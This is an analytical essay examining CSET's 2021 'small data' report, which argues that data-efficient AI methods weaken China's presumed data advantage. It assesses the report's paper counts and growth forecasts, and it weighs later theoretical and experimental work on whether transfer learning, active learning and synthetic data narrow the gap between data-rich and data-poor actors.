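# CSET's small-data thesis: do data-efficient methods weaken the advantage of having more data?

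## The report's argument and the belief it disputes

Most modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from examples, and they usually learn better from more of them. Many analysts have concluded that data is a strategic resource, and that China has an advantage in AI because it holds, or can easily obtain, more useful data than the United States. In September 2021, three researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, disputed that conclusion. In *Small Data's Big AI Potential*, Chahal, Toner and Rahkovsky (2021) described methods that need fewer labelled examples or less real-world data, and argued that these methods make China's advantage matter less than people tend to assume.

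The argument holds only if the methods reduce the amount of data needed and this reduction helps actors with little data more than actors with plenty. Evidence that the methods save data doesn't show who benefits more, because a company with a billion photos can use them too.

### How a model learns from examples

Hwang (2020), in *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition*, explains training with the example of a computer that learns to recognise cats. People collect many photos and mark the ones that show a cat, which produces labelled data, or examples with the right answer attached. A learning algorithm runs the photos through a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and changes those numbers whenever the model's output differs from the label. After enough rounds, the model can recognise cats in new photos.

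More examples help because a small set contains many coincidences. If every cat in the set happens to sit on a sofa, the model may learn to detect sofas. Extra photos make such coincidences less likely and cover cases the first batch missed. Labels are often the expensive part because a person has to supply them, and medical images require a doctor. Data is also only one of the four inputs Hwang lists, along with learning algorithms, skilled people and computing power, or "compute".

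### China as the Saudi Arabia of data

The best-known version of the belief comes from Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former head of Google in China, who said that data is the new oil and China is the new Saudi Arabia. *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (Gao and Wu, 2018) reports a speech in which Lee made the comparison and said that Chinese firms had dozens of times as much data as American ones from mobile payments, meal delivery and shared bikes. Lee also thought that breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, arrive once in several decades, and that in the years between them, whoever applies the last one best will lead. In such a period, he believed, data decides the outcome, and China's shortage of elite researchers does little harm.

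The idea spread quickly in Washington. Ryseff's *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* (2020) described the conventional wisdom that elite researchers and faster computers had once kept America ahead but that data now mattered more. Chahal and colleagues write that China's supposed lead is usually attributed to its large population, capacity to collect data and weak privacy protection.

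Chahal and colleagues cite a 2019 scorecard, the Center for Data Innovation's *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, for these grounds. The scorecard allotted 25 of its 100 points to data, and gave 11.6 of them to China, 8.1 to the United States and 5.4 to the European Union. It reported that 525 million people in China paid by phone in 2018, against 55 million in the United States, and it rated China's rules on collecting data the loosest of the three. But it also put the United States ahead on business data, health records, genetic data and detailed maps, and ahead on data overall after adjusting for the size of the workforce. So even the source that Chahal and colleagues chose to represent the belief supports a Chinese lead in only some kinds of data.

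Matt Sheehan, an analyst at the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo, had made that point directly a month earlier. In *Much Ado About Data* (2019), he compared the two countries on five properties of data and found no overall leader.

| Property | Who led in 2019 | Sheehan's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Neither clearly | Chinese firms grow faster at home, but American firms reach more users worldwide (Facebook 2.3 billion, WeChat 1.1 billion) |
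| Depth | China | Phones record far more of a city dweller's daily life, from meals to bike trips |
| Quality | United States | Records are more accurate, and more of them are digital and consistently structured |
| Diversity | United States | Users come from many countries and speak many languages |
| Access | China | Firms can use data from cameras in public spaces through deals with local governments |

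Sheehan called the assessment subjective, and he counted advantages without judging how much each one mattered. He ended by raising the possibility that AI systems could generate their own training data, which would make data less valuable relative to advanced chips and research talent. CSET's researchers would soon take up this idea. The belief in a Chinese data lead persists in a different form. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) places the advantage in company records and physical-world data, now that developers have largely used up the open web.

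### Five ways to need less data

Chahal and colleagues use "small data" to describe methods that reduce the need for large labelled datasets or for data collected from the real world. The name is slightly misleading because some of these methods use enormous amounts of other kinds of data. The authors sort the methods into five categories and acknowledge that the categories overlap and are not exhaustive.

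**Transfer learning** means training a model where data is plentiful and then adapting it to a task where data is scarce. CSET's example is an app that identifies rare birds. The developer may have only a handful of photos of each species, so the model trains first on ImageNet, a public collection of millions of labelled photos of everyday things. It learns a good deal about shapes and textures there, and then needs the few photos of rare birds only to learn what distinguishes those species. Practitioners call the first stage pretraining and the second fine-tuning. The CSET researchers' popular article in Scientific American, *'Small Data' Are Also Crucial for Machine Learning*, describes a real case in which a team in Bangalore started from an ImageNet model and used 45 training examples to teach it to find kidneys in ultrasound images.

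**Data labelling** covers problems with many raw examples but few labels. Sometimes a program generates the labels. In active learning, the model selects the unlabelled examples that would be most useful for training, and a person labels only those. Chahal and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer classifier that starts with 100 labelled photos, then selects 100 more for labelling.

That example comes from Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*. They began with 80 photos of benign lesions and 20 of malignant ones. To choose the next batch, they ran the model on each unlabelled photo several times with random parts of the model switched off. If every run gives a 50 per cent chance of cancer, the photo is probably just ambiguous, and a label would teach the model little. If one run gives 95 per cent and another 5 per cent, the predictions are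 confident but opposite, and a label would show which is right. Each photo's score is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the separate predictions. The score is about 0.71 bits for the two runs that disagree and zero for the runs that all return 50 per cent.

The savings in labels were uneven. On handwritten digits, a simpler task, the best selection rule needed 295 labels to reach a 5 per cent error rate, while random selection needed 835. On skin cancer, the chosen photos also beat random ones. After four rounds the model outperformed one trained on every available photo, but by then it had used roughly 500 of the 700 labels. Results also varied widely with the choice of test photos. Although the model started with 100 skin cancer photos, Gal and colleagues had built it from a network already trained on ImageNet, a very large dataset. The example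 therefore shows transfer learning at least as much as active learning.

**Artificial data generation**, now usually called synthetic data, means making new training examples instead of collecting them. The simplest way is to crop or rotate existing photos. In a more complex example, researchers used computer-aided design software to render realistic 3D images of household objects and added these to a set of real photos. Every method relies on assumptions about what real data look like, and Chahal and colleagues warn that the results are only as useful as those assumptions are valid.

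**Bayesian methods** start with expert knowledge, expressed as probabilities, and revise it as observations come in. For example, researchers who monitor earthquakes and nuclear tests have built the findings of seismology into a model, so those findings don't have to be learned again from scarce recordings. Bayesian methods also give realistic estimates of how uncertain their results are, which helps people see which extra measurement would be most useful. The category fits loosely among small-data methods because plenty of Bayesian research uses large datasets, and Chahal and colleagues acknowledge that they erred on the side of including it.

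**Reinforcement learning** is learning by trial and error from a reward signal, such as the points in a video game. A system that learns StarCraft this way may need immense amounts of data and compute. Chahal and colleagues still include the method because the system produces the data itself while it trains, often inside a simulation, so nobody has to gather or label anything beforehand. That makes sense for their purpose, since a government with a billion citizens' phone records has no head start at StarCraft. But it means their five categories share a weaker dependence on the kinds of data that China supposedly has in abundance, rather than a low need for data overall.

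### From saved data to a narrower gap

Chahal and colleagues spread the argument about national advantage over an introduction, a list of benefits and several endnotes. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Small-data approaches reduce the labelled or collected data that a task requires.
2. A large stock of such data is therefore worth less to its owner.
3. The gap in capability between data-rich and data-poor actors narrows.
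4. China's presumed lead in data is therefore a weaker advantage in AI than people assume.

The examples above support step 1, at least for particular tasks. Step 3 has the weakest support. Chahal and colleagues defend it for organisations, not countries. They argue that if a task needs less data, a small firm faces a lower barrier to entry against a big technology company. That is plausible, but a lower barrier doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap. Suppose a bird app once required 2,000 photos of each species and now requires 20. A newcomer with 20 photos of each can now enter the market, but the incumbent with 2,000 can use the new method too and may still have the better app. Whether the gap shrinks depends on how fast extra data stops helping, which economists have since modelled formally.

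The report acknowledges some of this in its endnotes. According to note 14, the need for compute and rare expertise may keep smaller actors behind even when data no longer does. Note 15 says that having a lot of relevant data for a specific task will probably remain useful in many circumstances, and that small-data approaches may open up machine learning only "in some areas". This comes close to withdrawing step 3 as a general claim. Note 21 says that transfer learning spares an organisation the work of cleaning messy data only if the source dataset is itself clean. If it isn't, the organisation has to clean it, but that work can serve several projects that share the dataset. In Scientific American, the authors also acknowledge that transfer works badly when the two tasks differ too much, which is a problem for some medical images because they have so little in common with ImageNet's photos.

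Chahal and colleagues claim three other benefits for the methods: less incentive to collect personal data, progress on problems where few records exist (such as for volcanoes that rarely erupt), and less time spent cleaning disorganised data at organisations like the US Department of Defense. None of these benefits depends on step 3, and they would be good reasons to care about the methods even if the argument about China failed.

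### The two papers of 2020

An earlier CSET paper made a more cautious version of the argument about China. In June 2020 Hwang argued that authoritarian governments have a built-in advantage in AI, partly because they can get training data more easily. He attributed this advantage to ease of access, not to the total amount of data they hold. Democracies could respond by weakening their own privacy laws, but he preferred that they change the technology. He urged them to fund "few-shot" learning (learning a task from very few examples), simulation, and self-play, in which a system improves by competing against itself. His main example was DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo had trained on 30 million moves from human games, and its successor AlphaZero reached expert level without any. Hwang thought public money was necessary because the big industrial laboratories already had abundant data and so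 had little reason to develop methods that do without it. Chahal and colleagues similarly suggest, tentatively, that Washington spend more on transfer learning.

Hwang attached two caveats. First, he expected only "narrow parity", meaning that democracies would catch up on the tasks these methods suit. Simulation works for a robot arm because engineers understand the physics of grasping, but it works less well for human emotions or crowd behaviour, where nobody can write down the rules. A drone trained in a virtual world without wind may also fly badly in the real one. Second, simulation and self-play replace collected data with computation, so a country that relies on them needs plentiful, affordable compute. Fine-tuning requires less compute from the user, who starts with a pretrained model and skips most of the training, although somebody still had to pay for the pretraining.

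Hwang proposed that democracies could erode the data advantage by investing in the right research. Chahal and colleagues went further and claimed that the existence of the methods already makes the advantage "less true than is often assumed". Their claim about the present needs more evidence than Hwang's proposal did.

The other paper, CSET's *Messier than Oil* (July 2020), disputes the belief on different grounds. Chahal, Ryan Fedasiuk and Carrick Flynn argued that comparing countries by their total volume of raw data makes little sense, because data that serves one purpose may be useless for another. They argued that an advantage goes to the country that first has data stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for a particular application. China's access to commercial data is therefore unlikely, in their view, to help its armed forces much. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the paper on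 the education site deeplearning.ai, gives the example that traffic data from civilian self-driving cars would not help a self-driving tank cross a landscape full of shell holes.

This is a strong objection to the oil comparison, but it does not depend on small-data methods and is even slightly at odds with them. Chahal, Fedasiuk and Flynn saw little ability to transfer commercial data *and models* to military uses, yet transfer learning consists of moving what a model has learned from one domain to another. If Chinese data from city streets is of little use on a battlefield, an American model pretrained on civilian images should also be of limited use to the Pentagon. They did mention that newer methods might make large real-world datasets less important, but they said it was unclear how useful those methods would be to the military.

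Toner told Politico, in an interview that CSET reposted, that she and her co-authors hoped their 2021 report would "mythbust" the idea, common in Washington, that data is a huge strategic asset and that the United States is at a disadvantage because China has so much more of it. She said both points were "not actually correct". She and her co-authors are less blunt in the report, where they call the conventional view of data "not completely inaccurate" and allow that relevant data will remain useful. In the same interview, Chahal made the more defensible claim that a large population generating raw data does not by itself confer an advantage, and that more depends on "what you do with that data".

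## What the report's counts of research papers show

The second half of *Small Data's Big AI Potential* counts research papers to find which small-data approaches were growing, which countries led in them and who funded the work. Chahal and colleagues called their findings "exploratory rather than definitive". The counts show where researchers put their effort, and which country might be well placed if the methods turn out to matter. They don't test the report's central claim, because a paper on transfer learning is counted whether or not its method saved any data, and growth in the number of papers doesn't show that anyone with little data caught up with anyone who had plenty.

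### From 109.8 million papers to 150 clusters

CSET had merged five databases, one of them Chinese, into a corpus of 109.8 million papers, about 90 per cent of the world's scholarly output. The unit of analysis is the research cluster, a group of papers that cite one another more than chance would predict. CSET used an algorithm to divide a network of 1.4 billion citation links into about 127,000 clusters, as *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) explains. Each cluster roughly corresponds to a community of researchers working on the same problem.

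To find relevant clusters, Chahal and colleagues asked technical experts for phrases typical of each category. They shortlisted a cluster if at least one phrase appeared in 10 per cent or more of its papers. For Bayesian methods, they also required more than 10 per cent of the papers to be about AI. They then looked at each cluster's ten core papers, ten most cited papers and ten most common phrases, and removed 91 clusters that were clearly about something else. "Active learning", for instance, is also a classroom technique, and psychologists also study reinforcement learning. That left 150 clusters with 80,324 papers.

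| Category | Phrases | Clusters kept | Clusters dropped | Papers, 2010–2020 | AI papers in the average cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning | transfer learning; zero-shot, one-shot or few-shot learning | 9 | 3 | 8,102 | 78% |
| Data labelling | automatic image annotation; semi-supervised learning; active learning | 16 | 17 | 11,405 | 74% |
| Artificial data | synthetic data; virtual sample generation | 4 | 10 | 1,433 | 45% |
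| Bayesian methods | any phrase with "Bayesian" | 78 | 15 | 32,247 | 41% |
| Reinforcement learning | reinforcement learning | 43 | 46 | 27,137 | 63% |

Bayesian methods and reinforcement learning account for 74 per cent of the papers. These two categories have the loosest connection to small datasets, so most of the work counted as "small-data research" may use a great deal of data. Transfer learning, which the policy advice is based on, makes up 10 per cent.

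The search method included papers on other subjects and could miss relevant ones. Chahal and colleagues counted every paper in a selected cluster, even if nine in ten never used the search phrase. In one artificial-data cluster, only 6 per cent of the papers were about AI. The phrases for transfer learning didn't include "pretraining" or "fine-tuning", so a cluster on pretrained language models would qualify only if enough of its papers also used one of the listed terms. The researchers tried "simulation" and "self-play" as phrases for artificial data, but dropped them after getting no relevant results. Hwang had placed much of his hope in those methods a year earlier.

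### What the growth index measures

Research on transfer learning started the decade small and grew faster than the other four categories in all but two years between 2011 and 2020. Reinforcement learning research grew quickly only after 2015, Bayesian research grew steadily, and research on labelling and artificial data stayed small. Chahal and colleagues inferred that transfer learning would probably work better and become more widely used. That is a reasonable guess, but research on a topic also grows because its problems are still unsolved.

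For the years to 2023, Chahal and colleagues used a forecasting model from Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*. The model scores a cluster on how new its papers are, whether they have begun to cite newer work, how many appeared in 250 leading journals, and how recently the cluster's share of world publications peaked. The score indicates how likely the cluster is to undergo "extreme growth", meaning that its share of world publications rises by at least 8 per cent a year. Chahal and colleagues describe the threshold as 8 per cent growth in the *number* of papers, which is slightly lower, since Klavans and colleagues equate 8 per cent growth in share with about 10 per cent growth in papers.

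CSET used the scores to rank about 55,000 clusters. The nine transfer-learning clusters had an average rank of 3,761, and Chahal and colleagues converted this into a "future growth index":

100,000 ÷ 3,761 = 26.6

The index is based on the inverse of a category's average rank, so it is not a growth rate. If a category's average rank doubled to 7,522, its index would halve to 13.3, but nothing in the model implies that it would grow half as fast. The division also exaggerates differences near the top. Falling from rank 1,000 to rank 2,000 lowers the index by 50 points, while falling from 10,000 to 20,000 lowers it by five. Transfer learning was the only category with a higher index than AI research as a whole, and Chahal and colleagues described it as "far outstripping" the other four. The ranks support that order, but the division accounts for part of the gap on their chart.

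An average rank of 3,761 wasn't clearly high enough to count as extreme growth either. Rahkovsky and colleagues included only the top 2,000 clusters in that category, while CSET's *Measuring AI RC Growth* included 4,187. The average transfer-learning cluster would miss the first cut-off and just make the second, though a few of the nine clusters may have ranked much higher than the average.

### How the forecast held up

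Klavans and colleagues first tested the model on 2014 data from Scopus, a large commercial database, and compared its forecasts with what had happened by 2017. Of the computing clusters that the model flagged, 43 per cent went on to extreme growth, and these made up 65 per cent of all the computing clusters that did. Both figures exceeded the benchmarks of 33 and 50 per cent, which they took from three-day storm forecasts. Their top ten forecasts from 2018 for a branch of AI included few-shot learning, a cluster that had only 53 papers that year.

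The model did worse on CSET's own corpus, where the citation links are less complete. Rahkovsky and colleagues scored it by dividing the correct forecasts by the sum of correct forecasts, false alarms and misses. The storm benchmark scores 0.25 on this measure. In tests on three past periods, the model averaged 0.17 for all clusters and 0.19 for AI clusters. The AI scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.43, mainly because the clustering algorithm is partly random and grouped the AI papers differently between runs. The paper reporting these tests came out in April 2021, five months before the small-data report, and Rahkovsky was an author of both. The small-data report gives no accuracy figure for the forecast, although it adds "if accurate" when it discusses China's expected growth.

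CSET has since abandoned the model. *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), reports that only about 10 per cent of the clusters the model flagged went on to extreme growth. In the historical data that ETO used to train a replacement, a little under 9 per cent of clusters grew that fast. If the share was similar among the clusters the old model chose from, its forecasts were hardly better than picking clusters at random. The replacement is a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster instead of four.

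The model could be poor overall and still be right about transfer learning. An earlier review, *Research Frontiers in Transfer Learning* (2019), also forecast rapid growth in that field. It found 1,289 articles in the Web of Science database and fitted an exponential curve that implied a doubling within three years. Both forecasts were extrapolations, and later counts check them only indirectly.

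The most useful of these counts is in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), which sorted 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences by topic. The conferences accepted 6,389 papers in 2020 and 12,121 in 2023, so a topic had to almost double in three years to keep its share. Reinforcement learning papers grew 8.7-fold between 2017 and 2025, compared with 8.1-fold for all papers, which fits the CSET forecast that the topic would not grow much faster than the field. Transfer learning is not among the top 20 topics.

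That absence probably reflects how researchers label their work more than how often they use the method. Papers with "language model" among their keywords rose from fewer than 340 a year before 2023 to 3,720 in 2025. Developers build these models by pretraining and fine-tuning, the two stages of transfer learning. Khanbayov and Kurban found that "pre-trained language models" peaked as a topic in 2021 at the main conference on language processing, then was absorbed into the broader label "large language models". Once nearly everyone uses a technique, authors have less reason to name it in a title. Counting phrases can therefore miss a method's success, and the forecast about transfer-learning papers remains neither confirmed nor refuted.

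The forecast may have underrated synthetic data. In 2021 the model ranked this category below AI as a whole, but ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* later listed a cluster on synthetic data for machine learning among fast-growing topics. One cluster is weak evidence, although the original category contained only four.

### China publishes more on transfer learning

China and the United States produced the most papers in all five categories. China led in transfer learning and data labelling, and the United States led in Bayesian methods, reinforcement learning and artificial data. The other eight countries in the top ten for small-data research were all US allies or partners. Some of the allies' totals are inflated, because a paper with authors in three countries counts once for each country, and British, Canadian and Australian researchers co-author with foreigners more often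 than American or Chinese researchers do.

The United States led every category in citations, which Chahal and colleagues adjusted for the age of the papers because older ones have had longer to collect them. China came second in four categories and seventh in Bayesian methods. On the h-index, which combines the number of papers with how often others cite them, China still led in data labelling but was second in transfer learning.

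Gaps in the data weaken both comparisons. In the October 2020 version of the corpus, 40.6 million of the 104.9 million clustered papers had no recorded country. CSET also matched only about half of the non-Chinese references in its Chinese database, compared with about three quarters of the references in Web of Science. If Chinese authors cite Chinese work more than foreign authors do, the unmatched references would make Chinese work look less influential than it is. Because the search phrases were in English, Chinese-language papers counted only if they had English abstracts or cited enough English-language work to be placed in a relevant cluster.

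Chahal and colleagues also forecast that China's transfer-learning research would grow much faster than America's, and concluded that China might pull further ahead in number of papers. Their method supports this only indirectly. They gave each existing paper the forecast rank of its cluster and averaged the ranks for each country. The average shows whether a country's researchers already work in clusters that are forecast to grow, not how much the country itself will publish. China would pull further ahead only if it kept its share of those clusters as they expanded.

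Even so, China's lead in papers weakens the hope that small-data methods favour the United States. If transfer learning makes a large data stockpile less valuable, China, which supposedly has that stockpile, was also publishing the most on transfer learning. Researchers publish most of these techniques openly, which reduces the problem because American firms can use Chinese methods. But Chinese firms can also use American ones, so America's lead in citations gives it little exclusive benefit.

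### The case for more government money

The funding figures cover only the 20 to 30 per cent of papers for which Chahal and colleagues knew the type of funder. Worldwide, governments funded a larger share of small-data research than of AI research overall. In the United States, the government funded a smaller share of small-data research than of AI research overall, and companies funded a larger one. The Chinese government's share was also smaller than in AI overall, except for research on artificial data, but the difference was less than in the United States.

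Papers with known funders may differ systematically from the rest, although Chahal and colleagues saw no reason to think so. Rahkovsky and colleagues found that China's main science foundation appeared in the acknowledgements of about 70 per cent of Chinese AI papers, while the US National Science Foundation appeared in 12 per cent of American ones. They concluded that missing data made direct comparisons between funding bodies impossible. The small-data report reduces this problem by comparing each country's small-data research with its own AI research.

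Chahal and colleagues suggested "tentatively", from these figures and the growth forecast, that transfer learning might deserve more US government funding. They said the government share might be low either because officials gave the field low priority or because companies were unusually keen on it. If companies' enthusiasm is the reason, there may be no shortage for public money to fill, since the government's share can fall even while its spending rises. The American figures also fit poorly with Hwang's view that big companies had little reason to develop these methods themselves.

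In *Don't Neglect 'Small-Data' AI*, published in Defense One in February 2023, the analyst Vincent Carchidi cited the CSET report and repeated its advice with much less caution. He urged the Pentagon to invest in stages. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would first buy a few transfer-learning systems for tasks that need highly specific data, and tell companies that it wanted more. It would then add such systems alongside existing ones, and eventually replace some of those with "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit reasoning. Neuro-symbolic AI isn't among the report's five categories, and the report's paper counts offer no evidence about it. Carchidi wrote that China's data advantage holds only if "big data AI is the only game in town". He mentioned that the US and China compete closely in small-data methods, but not that China was publishing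 more papers on transfer learning, the method he wanted the Pentagon to buy first.

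## What theory and experiments say about who gains

More than a year before the CSET report, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) concluded that many people are only partly right to assume that methods that need less data would erode the lead of data-rich AI companies.

### Access and performance

Tucker and colleagues treat a system's performance as a function of its training data. More data always helps, but beyond some point each extra batch helps less than the last. A method that improves data efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that firms need less data to reach a given level of performance, so more of them can reach it. The performance effect is that a given dataset yields better performance, so the firm already ahead improves too. CSET's argument about small firms and lower barriers to entry relies on the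 access effect.

Who gains more depends on how the method works, and Tucker and colleagues offer two simple models. In one, the method has the same effect as giving every firm the same amount of extra data. They think this may fit transfer learning and simulation, where examples from elsewhere replace some of a firm's own. In the other, the method multiplies the value of whatever data a firm has, as active learning or better sensors might.

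The table shows an illustrative calculation that isn't in the paper. In it, a data-rich firm has 100 units of data and a data-poor firm has 1. Quadrupling a firm's data halves its error rate, and the data-poor firm starts with an error rate of 50%.

| | Poor firm's data | Rich firm's data | Lead | Poor firm's errors | Rich firm's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 100 | 100:1 | 50% | 5% |
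| Method adds 10 units to each | 11 | 110 | 10:1 | 15% | 4.8% |
| Method multiplies data by 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 100:1 | 16% | 1.6% |

The two methods help the data-poor firm about equally. The data-rich firm gains very little from the first and a lot from the second. Even with the second method, the gap between the firms falls from 45 percentage points to 14. The lead therefore narrows when measured in percentage points but stays the same when measured as a ratio of error rates, since the data-poor firm still makes ten times as many mistakes.

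Tucker and colleagues give several reasons why the performance effect may be worth more to the rich firm. Firms with the most data tend to have the most customers and products, and a tool that raises user engagement by 5 per cent earns more for a company with more users. The rich firm is also ahead in every row of the table, so neither method would change the winner in a market where the best product takes nearly all the sales.

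Some products, such as self-driving cars, are also worthless until they reach a certain accuracy. If a product sells only when its error rate is below 2 per cent, the multiplying method gives the rich firm a monopoly. But if 20 per cent is good enough, either method lets the poor firm into a market that the rich firm had to itself. Small improvements can also matter a great deal when a system is already nearly perfect. With the multiplying method, the rich firm's system goes from completing an average of 19 tasks before its first mistake to 62, while the poor firm's goes from 1 to 5.

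CSET's argument also assumes that a stock of data loses value when methods improve. Tucker and colleagues leave this open, because they think an extra unit of data becomes less useful under the adding model and more useful under the multiplying model. Their claim about the multiplying model isn't true in general. With the error curve used in the table, multiplying everyone's data by ten cuts the benefit of one more unit by about two-thirds, because there are fewer errors left to remove. On this point, the theory supports CSET more than Tucker and colleagues suggest.

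### What pretraining does to a 100-fold lead

Their paper reports no experiments, so it can't show which model is closer to the truth. The best early evidence came from OpenAI a year later. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models saw only Python, while others first went through pretraining on ordinary English text. For each pretrained model, the researchers worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. They called this amount the effective data transferred, and when the Python was scarce it followed a simple rule:

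effective data transferred = k × (fine-tuning data)^0.18 × (model size)^0.38

Model size here is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and k is a constant. A model with 40 million parameters, trained on 300,000 characters of Python, performed as if it had roughly 1,000 times as much Python to train on.

The small exponent on fine-tuning data matters most for the question of who gains. If two firms fine-tune the same pretrained model and one has 100 times as much Python, its lead in effective data is 100^0.18, or about 2.3-fold. Using a pretrained model ten times as large multiplies effective data by 10^0.38, or about 2.4. So a firm with a hundredth of the data could make up the difference by starting with a model ten times as large. When the pretraining mix included other programming languages, the exponent on fine-tuning data fell to 0.096, which would shrink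 the lead in effective data from about 2.3-fold to about 1.6-fold.

This is the strongest experimental support for the claim that small-data methods narrow gaps. It also means the lead can pass to whoever has the larger pretrained model, which may be the same big company that led before.

OpenAI fitted the law in 2021 to models that are small by current standards, and only for one target, Python. The law applies only while a firm has no more than a tenth of the data it would need to get within about 1 per cent of the best result possible for a model of that size. Beyond that point, a firm's own data starts to outweigh what pretraining supplies, and the firm with more data regains its lead. When Python data was plentiful, small models pretrained on English ended up worse than models trained from scratch, an effect Hernandez and colleagues called "ossification". This is little help to a rival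 with less data, because a firm with that much data can skip the pretraining.

Later studies fitted other equations, and these have different implications for who gains. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took a model with 2.8 billion parameters at 15 stages of its pretraining and fine-tuned it on small samples from five datasets. The results fitted this equation:

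loss = (A × pretraining^−α + G) × (fine-tuning data)^−β + E

Loss measures how badly the model predicts, and E is the part that no training can remove. G is the "transfer gap", which remains however long pretraining lasts. It ranged from 0.17 for mathematics papers to 2.57 for an encyclopedia of invented people. Barnett concluded that where the gap is large, money is better spent on collecting data for the task than on more pretraining. That would protect the owner of an unusual dataset. The equation also implies, though Barnett doesn't say so, that pretraining preserves the ratio between firms' data. It shrinks the bracket by the same proportion for everyone, which has the same effect as multiplying every firm's data by the same number, so a 100:1 lead stays at 100:1.

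Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, studied image classifiers with up to 38 million parameters. They concluded that pretraining data mattered most, then model size, and that fine-tuning data had a fairly modest effect. Under their equation, which adds the three contributions together, pretraining lowers every firm's error rate by the same number of percentage points and doesn't change the gap due to fine-tuning data.

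None of the three studies set out to measure a gap between rivals, and each equation was chosen only because it fit that study's data. For a 100-fold lead, the work by Hernandez and colleagues deserves the most weight because they varied the fine-tuning data roughly a thousandfold, compared with about a hundredfold for Barnett and twentyfold for Yang and colleagues. Still, if the narrowing depends this much on the choice of equation, the 2.3-fold figure is not a safe general rule.

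Yang and colleagues also used a small trained model to guide the training of a larger one. This lowered errors when the pretraining set was small, but the benefit shrank as the set grew towards 1.3 million images, and eventually the guided models did worse than ordinary ones. On any measure, such a method would narrow the gap between data-rich firms and those with less data, because data-rich firms would have no use for it.

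### Choosing examples and making them up

The evidence for active learning is more mixed than the skin-cancer example in the CSET report suggests. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (October 2026) compared active learning with random selection for designing the rubber channel that guides a car window. With about 76,000 labels chosen by active learning, the model explained 98.4 per cent of the variation in the test data. With the best random sample, which had 60,000 labels, it explained 97.4 per cent, and with all 886,215 labels it explained 97.6 per cent. But the average error was about a quarter higher with the chosen labels than with the random ones. Active learning had prevented large errors but produced more small ones, so whether it saved any data depends on which kind of error matters.

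Results also depend on what the methods are compared with. In *nnActive* (2025), a test of active learning on three-dimensional medical scans, every method beat random selection, but most couldn't reliably beat random selection that favoured the parts of the scan showing the structures of interest.

*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) lists conditions under which active learning can do no better than random selection, or worse. These include a cold start (when the model has had too little training to identify useful examples), selecting examples in large batches, and selecting from data that differ from the data the system will encounter in use. The review also warns that reported results for random selection differ by as much as 13 per cent between studies with the same dataset and settings, which is enough to create or hide a modest advantage.

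Even when active learning works, it is poor support for CSET's argument about China. China's supposed advantage was largely a stock of raw records, and active learning should make such a stock more useful to its owner by picking out the few records worth labelling.

There is a better case that synthetic data helps those who have little data, but the best controlled results are discouraging. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) tested the recent and popular idea of training a language model on artificial sequences before it reads any text. A program can produce these sequences without limit, and examples include nested brackets and the evolving patterns of a cellular automaton. The hope is that the model picks up general habits, such as keeping track of which brackets are still open. They gave every method the same compute and 100 million tokens of real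 text (a token is a word or part of one). Repeating the real text worked better than training on any of the artificial sequences they tested.

They also traced an earlier success to a weak baseline. With the original set-up, they reproduced a 5.4 per cent improvement in prediction from cellular automata, but it disappeared when they changed the random values from which training starts. Adding the artificial phase to normal training, without replacing any of it, did help at 50 million and 100 million tokens of real text, but the benefit had gone by a billion tokens. CSET's argument depends on a benefit that fades as data grows, as this one did, but a billion tokens is very little text for a language model, so only very data-poor developers would gain.

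Text written by another model is more useful, provided it doesn't replace too much real text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) trained billion-parameter models on various mixtures of synthetic and web text. Purely synthetic text was never clearly better than ordinary web text, and purely textbook-style text was notably worse. A mixture with one-third textbook-style text overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, while a mixture with two-thirds did not.

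Scale may limit this method as well. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) had a small model rewrite each document in up to 16 ways. The paraphrases helped small models that had little text to train on. The researchers tested models of only up to 600 million parameters, but their extrapolation suggests that paraphrases stop helping at around 7 billion.

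### Buying data with compute

A developer who runs out of text can also train on the same text again, which takes more compute but no new data. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared models trained repeatedly on the same data with otherwise identical models trained on fresh text. A token on its second pass was worth 87 to 102 per cent of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes in models with short training runs for their size, and after about ten passes in the longest runs.

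With one fixed training recipe, extra compute did harm beyond a certain point. For 500 million tokens of text, Chai and Xiong's fitted curves put the best model at 164 million parameters and about five passes through the text. For a billion tokens, it was 297 million parameters and slightly more passes. By that estimate, a developer with twice the text can make good use of nearly four times the compute, so under an ordinary recipe compute doesn't simply replace data.

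Researchers disagree about whether training on the same text repeatedly favours developers with less data. Qin and colleagues found that repeated text loses value as a developer has more fresh text per parameter, which would help those with less. Chai and Xiong found the opposite. After eight passes, repeated text was worthless or harmful in their runs with five tokens per parameter, but it kept about 65 per cent of the value of fresh text in runs with 300. Their method is better because they took the values from measured runs, whereas Qin and colleagues inferred theirs from a fitted curve, which can magnify small errors.

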